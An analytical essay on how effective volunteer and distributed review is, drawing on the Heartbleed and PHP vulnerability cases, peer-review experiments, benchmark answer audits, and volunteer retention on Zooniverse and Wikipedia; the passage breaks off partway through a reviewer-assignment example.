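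OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and anyone could have read it in the two years before the flaw became public in April 2014. In 2015 Jim Zemlin, the executive director of the Linux Foundation, said of the large open-source vulnerabilities of 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

One core OpenSSL developer reviewed the code before accepting it and also missed the unchecked length, as a single reviewer ordinarily might. A few more independent reviewers would have made a miss much less likely, but OpenSSL had hardly any. Its millions of users relied on the library without reading its code, and the flaw didn't disrupt their use of it.

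The two critical flaws that the PHP project fixed on 21 October 2026 had lasted much longer. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), both allowed an attacker, under the right conditions, to run code on a server without logging in. In the first, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at a specific moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid. In the second, an error at a specific point could leave PHP referring to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

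Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade and that PHP runs on some 70% of websites. Cisco Talos' *Two critical RCEs in PHP core* (2026) lists every version since 5.4 as affected. PHP 5.4 was released in March 2012, the same month OpenSSL released the Heartbleed bug, so if that range is right, the flaws survived for more than 14 years. The starting point is a little uncertain because the same range appeared in material that leaked the day before the fix, and Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the leak was right about the severity but wrong about most of the details.

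These flaws were in PHP's memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP website uses. In Raymond's terms, PHP had an enormous number of testers, who ran this code constantly. But ordinary traffic would very rarely hit the memory limit at the one harmful moment, and if it did, the site's owner would probably see an unexplained crash and restart the server. Finding the cause took someone who understood PHP's internals and was looking for ways to attack it.

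In 2024, a public funder, the Sovereign Tech Agency, paid for PHP's first external security audit in years. While fixing something the auditors had reported, a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation noticed early signs of the memory-limit problem. No one on the project had noticed it in the roughly twelve years before this paid work.

Then the second half of Raymond's claim failed, because the fix was not obvious to anyone. The security team developed several competing repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, opened a new way to knock servers offline, or forced changes on many extensions that other people maintained. The team needed consensus and couldn't reach it. No one had yet shown that the flaw allowed an attacker to take over a server, and the few developers who knew that part of PHP well enough had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. The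 Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". More readers would have helped only if one of them had produced a better repair or proved how dangerous the flaw was.

That proof came in August 2026. The security firm Calif had begun an audit on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a PHP server through the memory-limit flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause. Whittaker credits AI with helping Calif's team turn the flaw into a working attack. Two weeks after those reports, the security firm Wiz reported another line of attack.

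Nobody found the flaw for about twelve years. Then an audit found part of it, and later three groups found it within a fortnight. If each reader had a small, constant chance of finding it, we would expect the discoveries to be more spread out. The detection rate seems to have jumped when specialists began looking with new tools, most of them as part of their jobs. Volunteers can now use similar tools, so the episode doesn't show that only paid staff could have found the flaw, but fourteen years of open access had not been enough to expose it fully.

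From 11 August the Foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority, eventually working around the clock and through weekends. The Foundation says it could not have put several people on the problem full time without its funding. The October repair still left one flaw partly open. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed it on 19 November, along with six other critical flaws.

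## What studies of papers and other technical documents show

Journals have relied on unpaid expert reviewers for far longer than software projects have. Two medical journals have tested their reviewers much as researchers tested code reviewers, by planting errors in a paper, sending it out for review, and counting how many of the errors each reviewer reported.

### Planted errors in medical papers

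For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and co-authors sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript about an invented drug trial, claiming that propranolol relieved migraine. Of the 203 who replied, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who wanted to reject the paper found 39% of its major errors, compared with 17% for the few who wanted to accept it.

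Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom replied. They tested whether reviewers did better when they couldn't see the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither made a difference, and reviewers in every group found about two weaknesses on average. Smith (1997), the BMJ's editor, reports in the editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. If every reviewer had had the same 25% chance of finding each weakness, only about 10% would have found none, so some reviewers must have been much less careful or less able than others.

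*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest experiment, in which 607 BMJ reviewers were each sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning participants to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

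| | Baxt | Godlee | Schroter, first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 203 | 221 | 607 enrolled |
| Planted errors | 10 major, 13 minor | 8 | 9 major, 5 minor |
| Average found | about 3.4 major | 2 | 2.58 major |
| Detection rate | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Found by three independent reviewers | 71% | 58% | 64% |

The last row uses the formula for independent reviewers. In Schroter's experiment, one reviewer misses a given major error with probability 0.71, so three reviewers all miss it with probability 0.71³, or 0.36. Together they would find an average of 64% of the major errors, or about 5.7 of the nine, with a 2% chance of finding all nine. These estimates are too high if some errors were much easier to see than others. For example, if each reviewer had a 0.6 chance of finding each of three errors and a 0.13 chance of finding each of the other six, the average detection rate would be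 the same, but three reviewers would find only about 4.9 errors.

The experiments may understate what reviewers can do. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, suggests that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. The test papers were also much worse than those the BMJ usually sends to reviewers. But reviewers don't seem to do better with real flaws. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

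Training helped reviewers slightly and temporarily in Schroter's trial, which gave one group a full-day workshop and another a self-study package. On the next paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the self-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages probably overstate how well the whole pool would have done.

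Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises ten trials of reviewer training. Only one measured error detection. Its trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and its untrained reviewers found 2.7, which closely matches the figures in Schroter's third paper. By the formula, training three reviewers would raise the share of errors they find together from 66% to 74%, while adding a fourth untrained reviewer instead would raise it to 76%.

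This gain is small compared with the gain from asking code reviewers to focus on security. In that case, researchers told reviewers what to look for in the code, whereas the BMJ training covered critical appraisal in general. But specific instructions don't always work. Cochrane also found that emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods and results.

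### How far independent panels agree

Conference reviewers look for errors, but they also decide which papers to accept. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how consistent these decisions are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits an experiment the pair ran in 2014, in which two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Both accepted 22 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

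The 2021 experiment was larger and gave much the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Again, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Decisions were no less consistent than in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold and the conference now relied on over 8,000 unpaid reviewers. This is fairly encouraging for enlarging a pool of volunteers, although consistency was not high to begin with.

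Much of the disagreement was about the papers' merit. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers to explain the disagreement. In 48% of responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a score is personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

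score = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

where f_i is the quality on which reviewers agree, b_j is how generous reviewer j is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variance of f came to 1.28 and that of ε to 1.27. Once general generosity is removed, about half of the variation in scores is therefore opinion that other reviewers don't share.

Averaging several reviewers' scores should cancel out some of their personal opinions. If those opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person panels would have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The observed correlation in 2014 was 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same panel moved towards each other in discussion without moving towards the other panel. In 2021, the correlation between panels was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards, so the replies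 and discussion barely increased agreement between the panels.

Disagreeing about a paper's merit is different from missing an error in it. Two people can fully understand a paper and still disagree about whether its idea is important, and further reading may never show that either was mistaken. But an error in a proof exists whether or not anyone notices it, and a reviewer who finds it can usually show it to the others.

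When reviewers are looking for errors, disagreement between two panels can be a sign that the second panel was worth having. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of detecting a given error, two panels of three have an 87% chance of finding it between them, and a 46% chance that only one panel finds it. A second opinion on whether a paper is interesting doesn't help in a comparable way.

A few of the NeurIPS disagreements were of this kind. Some respondents described an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that only one committee had found. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they thought each had a fatal flaw. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. We don't know how many flaws both committees missed, because nobody had planted known flaws in the papers. Cortes and Lawrence also point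 out that two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if both chose papers by counting their references.

### Review by a wider crowd

A journal can publish a paper and let anyone comment instead of choosing reviewers. Smith describes an early trial at the *Medical Journal of Australia*, which put some accepted papers online with their reviews about two months before printing them. Contributors, editors, reviewers and readers all appreciated it, but few papers changed. *Nature*'s open review trial in 2006 attracted few useful comments. The Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, had more success when it put plans for future reviews online with software for structured comments. Some plans changed as a result, perhaps partly because a plan is easier to change than a finished paper.

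Peer-to-Patent gave volunteers the narrower task of helping patent examiners find prior art, meaning earlier publications or products that already contain an invention's idea. Examiners search for prior art because an invention has to be new to receive a patent. In June 2007, New York Law School and the US Patent and Trademark Office began posting applications online, with the applicants' consent. Volunteers had four months to submit prior art and rate what others had submitted. The project then sent the ten best items to the examiner, who still decided whether to grant the patent.

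More than 2,000 people signed up in the first year. According to the project's 2008 anniversary report, examiners used the volunteers' prior art to reject claims in 9 of the first 23 applications they ruled on. This is a high rate for unpaid strangers, but the examiners might have found some of the same material themselves, and the project had no comparison group. Volunteers had also examined only a few dozen applications, while the patent office received more than 400,000 a year.

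The Institute for Replication gives teams of volunteer researchers the data from a published economics or political science paper and asks them to rerun the paper's code. Many of the teams meet at one-day events called replication games. They look for coding errors and check whether the result holds under reasonable changes to the analysis. The volunteers receive no wages, but the institute offers them co-authorship of a paper that combines the teams' results.

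*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur et al., 2024) reports on teams that rechecked 110 papers from leading journals. The teams could fully reproduce the published numbers for more than 85% of the papers. They found coding errors in about 25%, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages or broken file paths. They also ran 5,511 alternative analyses, and about 70% supported the original result.

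All these papers had passed peer review, so the journals' reviewers had either missed the errors or never had the chance to see them. The teams may have missed errors too, so the true share of papers with coding errors could be well above 25%.

The ERROR programme at the University of Bern, launched in 2024, pays experts to search influential published papers for mistakes. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the severity of the errors found. Authors have to consent and cooperate, and they receive a smaller payment. The consent requirement probably keeps out many of the papers most in need of checking, because authors who doubt their own results have good reason to refuse.

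ERROR's first reviews were too few to show how often this kind of search finds a serious mistake. Its budget is 250,000 francs to check about 100 papers over four years, or about 2,500 francs per paper.

### An exam with disputed answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say in *Humanity's Last Exam* that each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Outside experts wrote the questions and helped review them, so the project is a large trial of distributed expert work.

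The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Several leading AI models attempted each question first, and only questions the models got wrong went to human reviewers, who had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields to review. Each of these questions received one to three reviews, and organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final set.

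The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers of the exam's questions spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to check its accuracy fully. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos's *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the audit used one of the company's agents and independent specialists to check all 321 of these questions that had no images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

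One disputed question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. The auditors objected that oganesson is probably not a gas, and that estimates of the Earth's noble gases do not include it.

The organisers ran their own check and reported in a September 2025 revision of their paper that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed, a rule they considered close to the audit's. Counting every dissent catches more real errors but also produces more false alarms.

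Using models to filter questions made the reviewers' job harder. If a question has the wrong official answer, a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and about 13,000 got through. If 4% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and all of these got through, the filter would have raised the error rate to about 22% (2,800 of 13,000) before any human reviewer saw the questions.

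A more thorough check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. Outside experts examined all 2,500 questions, and the researchers compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several AI models. In-house experts at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company where the researchers work, made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed fixable, two independent teams proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, each labelled with the kind of specialist who might settle it.

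The team's list of defects also includes faulty notation and unnecessary steps in the explanation, so a revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. After revision, eight AI models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, and 7 to 10 points higher over the whole test. Some of this gain may come from the method itself, since Zhai and colleagues used disagreement with AI models as one sign that an official answer might be wrong.

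### Task, data, time and money

The planted-error experiments measured what share of known errors reviewers found. The replication teams and the exam's auditors reported how many items they found fault with, but we can't tell how much they missed. None of the projects changed one condition while keeping the others the same, so their success has several possible explanations.

The exam comes closest to a direct comparison, because different groups of experts examined the same questions. The original reviewers mainly helped contributors write precise questions that a computer could grade, while the auditors checked each answer against published research. Both groups had relevant training, so their different tasks probably explain much of the difference in what they found, although the auditors also had an AI agent to search the literature. Like the auditors, Peer-to-Patent's volunteers had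 a precise task, whereas a reviewer who has to judge a whole paper can write a reasonable report without checking the incorrect step.

Reviewers who have a small chance of finding an error with access to the data may have no chance without it. Even a skilled reviewer can't find a coding mistake from the finished paper alone, so adding reviewers won't help until the authors release the code.

A deadline alone does little, and setting time aside probably matters more. The BMJ gave its reviewers three weeks, and they found fewer than a third of the major errors. The replication games last only a day, but participants agree to spend that day on one paper, alongside colleagues.

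The evidence that pay helps reviewers find errors is weaker than the evidence that a precise task or access to data does. The replication teams found many errors without being paid, although they received co-authorship, which is valuable to academics. The exam offered half a million dollars in prizes, but for writing good questions, not for finding bad answers. ERROR does pay reviewers for finding mistakes, and comparing them with unpaid reviewers on the same papers would be a much better test of whether pay helps.

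Thorough checking also takes time away from other papers. Four people who each spend eight hours on one paper use 32 hours, enough to review eight papers if an ordinary review takes four hours. A project with a fixed number of volunteers therefore has to choose between finding more of the flaws in a few items and checking many items less carefully.

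## Who volunteers, and how long they stay

A project open to everyone can still have very few reviewers. People may never start, or they may stop within days. A few regulars may do most of the work, and volunteers may concentrate on a few popular items and leave the rest unread. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not help with the others.

### Few people start

*Nature*'s 2006 trial of open review drew many readers but few comments. For about four months, the journal invited authors whose papers had passed the editors' first check to post them for public comment, while chosen reviewers read them in the usual way. According to Research Information's *Scientists are reluctant to join in with open peer review*, authors agreed for only 71 papers, or 5%. The trial drew 5,600 page views a week but only 92 technical comments, roughly one per thousand views, and 33 papers received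 none. Editors thought only four comments made major points of the kind their chosen reviewers made. None added anything to those reviewers' reports that influenced a decision.

*Nature* didn't pay its chosen reviewers either, so money doesn't explain why they wrote reports and the readers didn't. A more likely reason is that an editor had asked each reviewer by name and was waiting for an answer. Readers also had little to gain. Science News' *Peer Review under the Microscope* points out that authors could hope favourable comments would help get their papers accepted, but the incentive to comment on someone else's paper was less clear.

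### Most stop soon, and a few do most of the work

The website Zooniverse asks volunteers to help scientists with simple tasks, such as sorting pictures of galaxies or transcribing old ships' logs. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni followed the seven projects that started there in 2010 for 180 days each. The projects attracted 100,386 participants, who gave 129,540 hours of work, worth about $1.55 million at the $12 an hour that American universities typically paid undergraduate assistants.

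The average participant gave 77 minutes, and most gave less. Only 27% came back on a second day. The 73% who never returned did 15% of the work, while the most active 10% did 79%. Even among those active on at least seven days, the average gap between visits grew from 5.2 days at the start to 8.3 days by the seventh visit. Activity was highest just after a project's launch and then declined, apart from spikes that often followed publicity, such as an article in *Time*.

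Sauermann and Franzoni conclude that crowds are better suited to working through an archive, where timing matters little, than to monitoring a continuous stream of data. AI output is such a stream. They also expect that fewer people can usefully take part in complex work such as proving theorems, because such work needs more coordination.

Sorting galaxies takes little training, so experts might behave differently. Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues studied a more skilled group in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* Their data covers 2,193 people and organisations that reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's programs, including Firefox. The work was unevenly divided here too, but less so than on Zooniverse. At Mozilla, 22% of reporters supplied 78% of the reports. For Linux, 28% supplied 72%, and for Apache, 41% supplied 59%.

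In a typical year, about half of the people who reported vulnerabilities in Linux or Mozilla's programs had never done so before. Among the ten most productive reporters, the median time between first and latest reports was three years for Linux and more than eight years for Mozilla. Around half of the reports came from people who named an employer or another affiliation, so not all of the reporters were volunteers.

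Relying on a small core of volunteers has some advantages. On Zooniverse, the most active participants were usually no faster than others on their first day, but they became faster with practice. However, flaws that the core tends to overlook may stay in the work for a long time because few other people are looking.

### Popular items get the attention

Of the seven Zooniverse projects, Planet Hunters attracted 28,828 participants and Galaxy Zoo Supernovae 3,186. The gap in hours was wider, at about 54,000 and 1,890 respectively. Both were astronomy projects that started in the same year.

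Wikipedia's volunteers also choose what they work on. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, they edited the article about the attack 2,857 times in 24 hours, according to *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). Yet several years later, Wikipedia's editors had rated only 0.36% of its articles "good", and most of the 1,000 they considered most important were still of poor quality.

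Extra volunteers at a popular project don't necessarily move to a neglected one. Only 83 of the more than 2,000 vulnerability reporters reported flaws in two or more of the four projects. Funding is also uneven. The Linux Foundation brought in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, brought in $2.4 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

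### How recruitment and retention set the size of the pool

Suppose R people join a project each month and monthly retention is r. If N people are active, (1 − r)N of them leave each month. The pool stops growing or shrinking when the number who leave equals the number who join, so its steady size is

N = R / (1 − r)

If a fraction r of volunteers stays on from each month to the next, the average volunteer stays for 1 / (1 − r) months. At 60% retention, that is 2.5 months, so a project that recruits 200 people a month settles at a pool of 500. The project could double the pool by recruiting 400 people a month or by raising retention to 80%.

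| | Recruits per month | Monthly retention | Average stay | Pool | In their seventh month or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 200 | 60% | 2.5 months | 500 | 23 |
| Twice the recruits | 400 | 60% | 2.5 months | 1,000 | 47 |
| Better retention | 200 | 80% | 5 months | 1,000 | 262 |

Both changes produce a pool of 1,000, but better retention leaves the project with more than five times as many experienced people and half as many newcomers to train each month. But recruitment enlarges the pool faster. Three months after the change, the project with more recruits would have 892 volunteers and the one with better retention would have 744.

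The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, which the Zooniverse figures contradict. Suppose instead that 184 of the 200 monthly recruits leave after one month, while the other 16 become regulars with 95% monthly retention. The pool would still be about 500 people, but 320 of them would be regulars, who stay 20 months on average. If the regulars' retention then fell from 95% to 90%, their number would eventually halve to 160. A project that tracked only sign-ups would miss this, because as many people would be joining as before.

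### Why people leave

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in March 2007, when 56,400 registered users made at least five edits. In 2026, Wikipedia's statistics page listed 37,167 users with more than five edits in the previous month, about a third fewer by a slightly stricter measure. The Pew analysis implies that about 270,000 users edit English Wikipedia at least once a month, so only about one in seven makes more than five edits.

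The decline began while Wikipedia was still gaining readers. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, describes a similar pattern in seven other large language editions. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, examined whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia had become less welcoming. With help from volunteers, they judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. From 2006 onward, the share of newcomers who were trying to help stayed fairly steady, at around 80%.

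These well-meaning newcomers became much less likely to stay. The share still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6% among those who started in the first half of 2006 to 11.7% among those who started a year later. Over the same period, the share who had an edit reversed in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%.

Wikipedia's editors built tools to cope with its rapid growth, including Huggle, which lets a person reject an edit with a single click. When newcomers tried to discuss a rejection, Huggle's users replied only 7% of the time, while editors who rejected edits by hand replied more than half the time. Newcomers were less likely to stay if their first edits were rejected, and there is weak evidence that they were even less likely to stay if the rejection was made with a tool.

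Reversals in the first session can't explain most of the decline. Even if the 18.2% of newcomers whose edits were reversed in that session had all left, and the others had stayed at the 2006 rate, 21% would have remained instead of 11.7%. Deleted articles, automated warnings and later rejections may have driven others away. Halfaker and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's rules had become harder for newer editors to change. Projects that now filter out poor AI submissions could have the same problem, because filters that save reviewers' time may also turn away people who would have become good reviewers.

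Overwork can drive experienced people away too. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers ranked burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, while those at smaller projects ranked code quality first.

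These are estimates from a small group, and they count poor work together with AI-generated work, some of which may be good. But they suggest that a large project can't easily spread extra work over its contributors. Most contributors write code, and only a few have the authority to accept it. Losing any of those few to burnout would hurt the project more than losing other contributors.

### Whether payment helps

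Paying reviewers might attract more of them, but it might also discourage people who give their time out of goodwill. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, made this objection to paying blood donors in 1970. A later experiment at Israeli day-care centres suggested that the damage can last. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the fines ended. The parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of a service rather than feel obliged to the staff.

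Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, tested for this kind of damage with 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They randomly assigned reviewers a six-week deadline, a four-week deadline, or a four-week deadline with $100 for meeting it. The shorter deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, and the payment cut it by about eight more days. Neither had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. After the payments ended, reviewers who had received them were no slower than those who had the four-week deadline but were never paid.

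The journal *Critical Care Medicine* later offered $250 to some of the 715 people it invited to review. Of those offered money, 53% accepted, compared with 48% of the others. With so few invitations, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, the journal would have to pay 53 people in every 100 it invited, 48 of whom would have reviewed for nothing, so each additional reviewer would cost about $2,650. Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner than unpaid ones and were of similar quality.

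When *Biology Open* paid a group of reviewers who had agreed in advance to respond within days, authors received a first decision in under a week on average, instead of more than a month. But the journal also changed its whole process, so payment may not explain most of the improvement.

In these trials, payment sped up reviews and showed no sign of reducing goodwill. It could still do subtler damage, such as causing resentment among unpaid reviewers who learn that others are paid. The trials also don't show whether paid reviewers find more flaws, because none of the journals planted errors in the papers.

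Payment for each report isn't essential either. Alexopoulos and colleagues could link at most 2% of the Linux vulnerabilities to people who had ever received a bounty, compared with up to 55% at Mozilla, yet Linux had a steady supply of new reporters. Many of them worked for companies with an interest in Linux, so they were often paid by salary instead of by bounty. Bounties can also attract people who care only about the money, which is partly why curl ended its bounty program.

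### Whether AI shrinks the future pool

Volunteer experts usually gain their skills through a job or a long education. If AI makes those paths less attractive, fewer people will be able to review difficult work in ten years. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, so their outlook may have worsened since.

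The survey measured expectations rather than actual departures, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Mathematicians who leave universities can still read proofs, but they would no longer have jobs where colleagues expect them to review papers and employers give them some credit for it. They would also gradually lose touch with current research.

Volunteering has already fallen on the programming site Stack Overflow. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated that activity there dropped by about 25% in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the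 average quality of posts didn't change noticeably, so the drop wasn't limited to simple or repetitive questions.

This doesn't mean there are fewer competent programmers, and someone who stops answering questions may have more time to review code. But people who ask a chatbot in private don't meet the experts who might have drawn them into a project, and their questions no longer give others a chance to practise explaining and correcting code.

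Many Wikipedia editors start by fixing a mistake they notice while reading, so a fall in readership could also reduce the number of new volunteers. The Pew analysis cites a fall of about 8% in human page views in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to AI. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the foundation's board, reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, but Henner thinks AI sped up a decline that had other causes. The number of new active editors on Wikimedia's sites fell by 20% between 2019 and 2024 but rose slightly in mid-2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025). It is hard to see a clear effect of AI in these figures. The Stack Overflow study is more convincing because it compared the site with others that ChatGPT affected less.

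AI could also enlarge the pool of volunteers by helping beginners understand unfamiliar code. Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved. But those who said new contributors need more mentoring outnumbered those who said they need less, and the mentors often also review the growing queue.

### What keeps volunteers

Wikipedia is 25 years old and still has tens of thousands of regular editors, far more than most organisations could afford to employ. It shows that volunteers can sustain a large project for decades even when most newcomers leave. Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* that recent arrivals make up a growing share of the Italian edition's active editors, alongside a stable group of veterans.

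It is harder to bring new people into positions of authority. On German Wikipedia, people who joined between 2001 and 2010 received 142 of the 168 administrator appointments. Early members have had longer to earn the role, but appointments have also become much rarer. A volunteer review project could have the same problem if it attracted many new readers but rarely let them approve work.

Personal contact probably helps volunteers stay. Well-meaning Wikipedia newcomers who received a message from another editor were more likely to keep editing, although those who stayed longer also had more time to receive one. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the Teahouse, which the Wikimedia Foundation set up to give new editors a friendly place to ask for help.

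Task size also matters, but smaller isn't always better. Barbosu and Gans (2017), in *Storm Crowds*, studied a Zooniverse project that changed its format so that volunteers could no longer divide the work as finely. Contributions per volunteer fell, but anonymous volunteers completed more whole tasks, with high-quality work. A code review project might get more from asking volunteers to check one short function completely than from inviting scattered comments on a long program.

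Volunteers need time to become good at difficult work. Mozilla's ten most productive reporters typically reached their best year about three years after their first report, and then continued for another four. Mozilla supported this work with bounties and its own security staff. A third of the reports came from inside the organisation, and the security staff accounted for much of that third. The leading reporters for the other three projects generally left too early to show such a long period of improvement.

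## Getting the work to someone competent to judge it

Expertise matching means getting each item to a reviewer who knows its subject well enough to judge it. Mozilla's best reporters took years to reach their peak, but their skill at finding flaws in Mozilla's programs would hardly help a project that needed someone to check a proof. An organiser can assign items to reviewers, as conferences do, or volunteers can pick their own, as they do on Wikipedia and in most open-source projects.

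### How a conference assigns papers

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, describe how AAAI, a large AI conference, matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers. Software first compared the text of each submission with each reviewer's past papers and gave the pair a score from 0 to 1. Reviewers also bid on papers, stating how willing they were to review them. The organisers then raised the text score to a power b that depended on the bid:

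match score = (text score)^b

The text score was raised to a power that depended on the reviewer's bid: 0.25 for an eager reviewer, 0.4 for a willing one, 0.67 for someone who would do it "in a pinch", 1 for someone who had not bid, and 20 for someone unwilling. Since text scores are never above 1, a smaller power gives a higher result. A text score of 0.5 becomes 0.84 for an eager reviewer and about 0.000001 for an unwilling one.

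With this formula, a reviewer's bid can outweigh their expertise. An eager reviewer with a text score of 0.2 gets a match score of 0.67 and ranks above a reviewer with a text score of 0.6 who did not bid. NeurIPS gave bids even more influence in 2024 by adding them to the text scores. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that some reviewers with a text score of zero received papers because they had bid "Very High". Under AAAI's formula, a reviewer with a text score of zero gets a match score of zero whatever they bid.

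The organisers also rule out conflicts of interest, such as a reviewer who has written papers with one of the authors. The last step is an optimisation. Let S_pr be the match score of paper p and reviewer r, and let x_pr be 1 if that reviewer gets that paper and 0 otherwise. The standard method chooses the assignment with the highest total,

Σ x_pr × S_pr

on condition that every paper gets the required number of reviewers and nobody gets more papers than the load limit allows. AAAI changed the standard method in 2026, partly to make bids harder to manipulate, and still reached about 97% of the highest possible total. Each of its two rounds took less than half an hour to compute.

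### When the best total leaves a paper badly served

A high total can hide a very poor match. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018), in *PeerReview4All*, give an example with three papers that need one reviewer each and three reviewers who can take one paper each. The match scores are:

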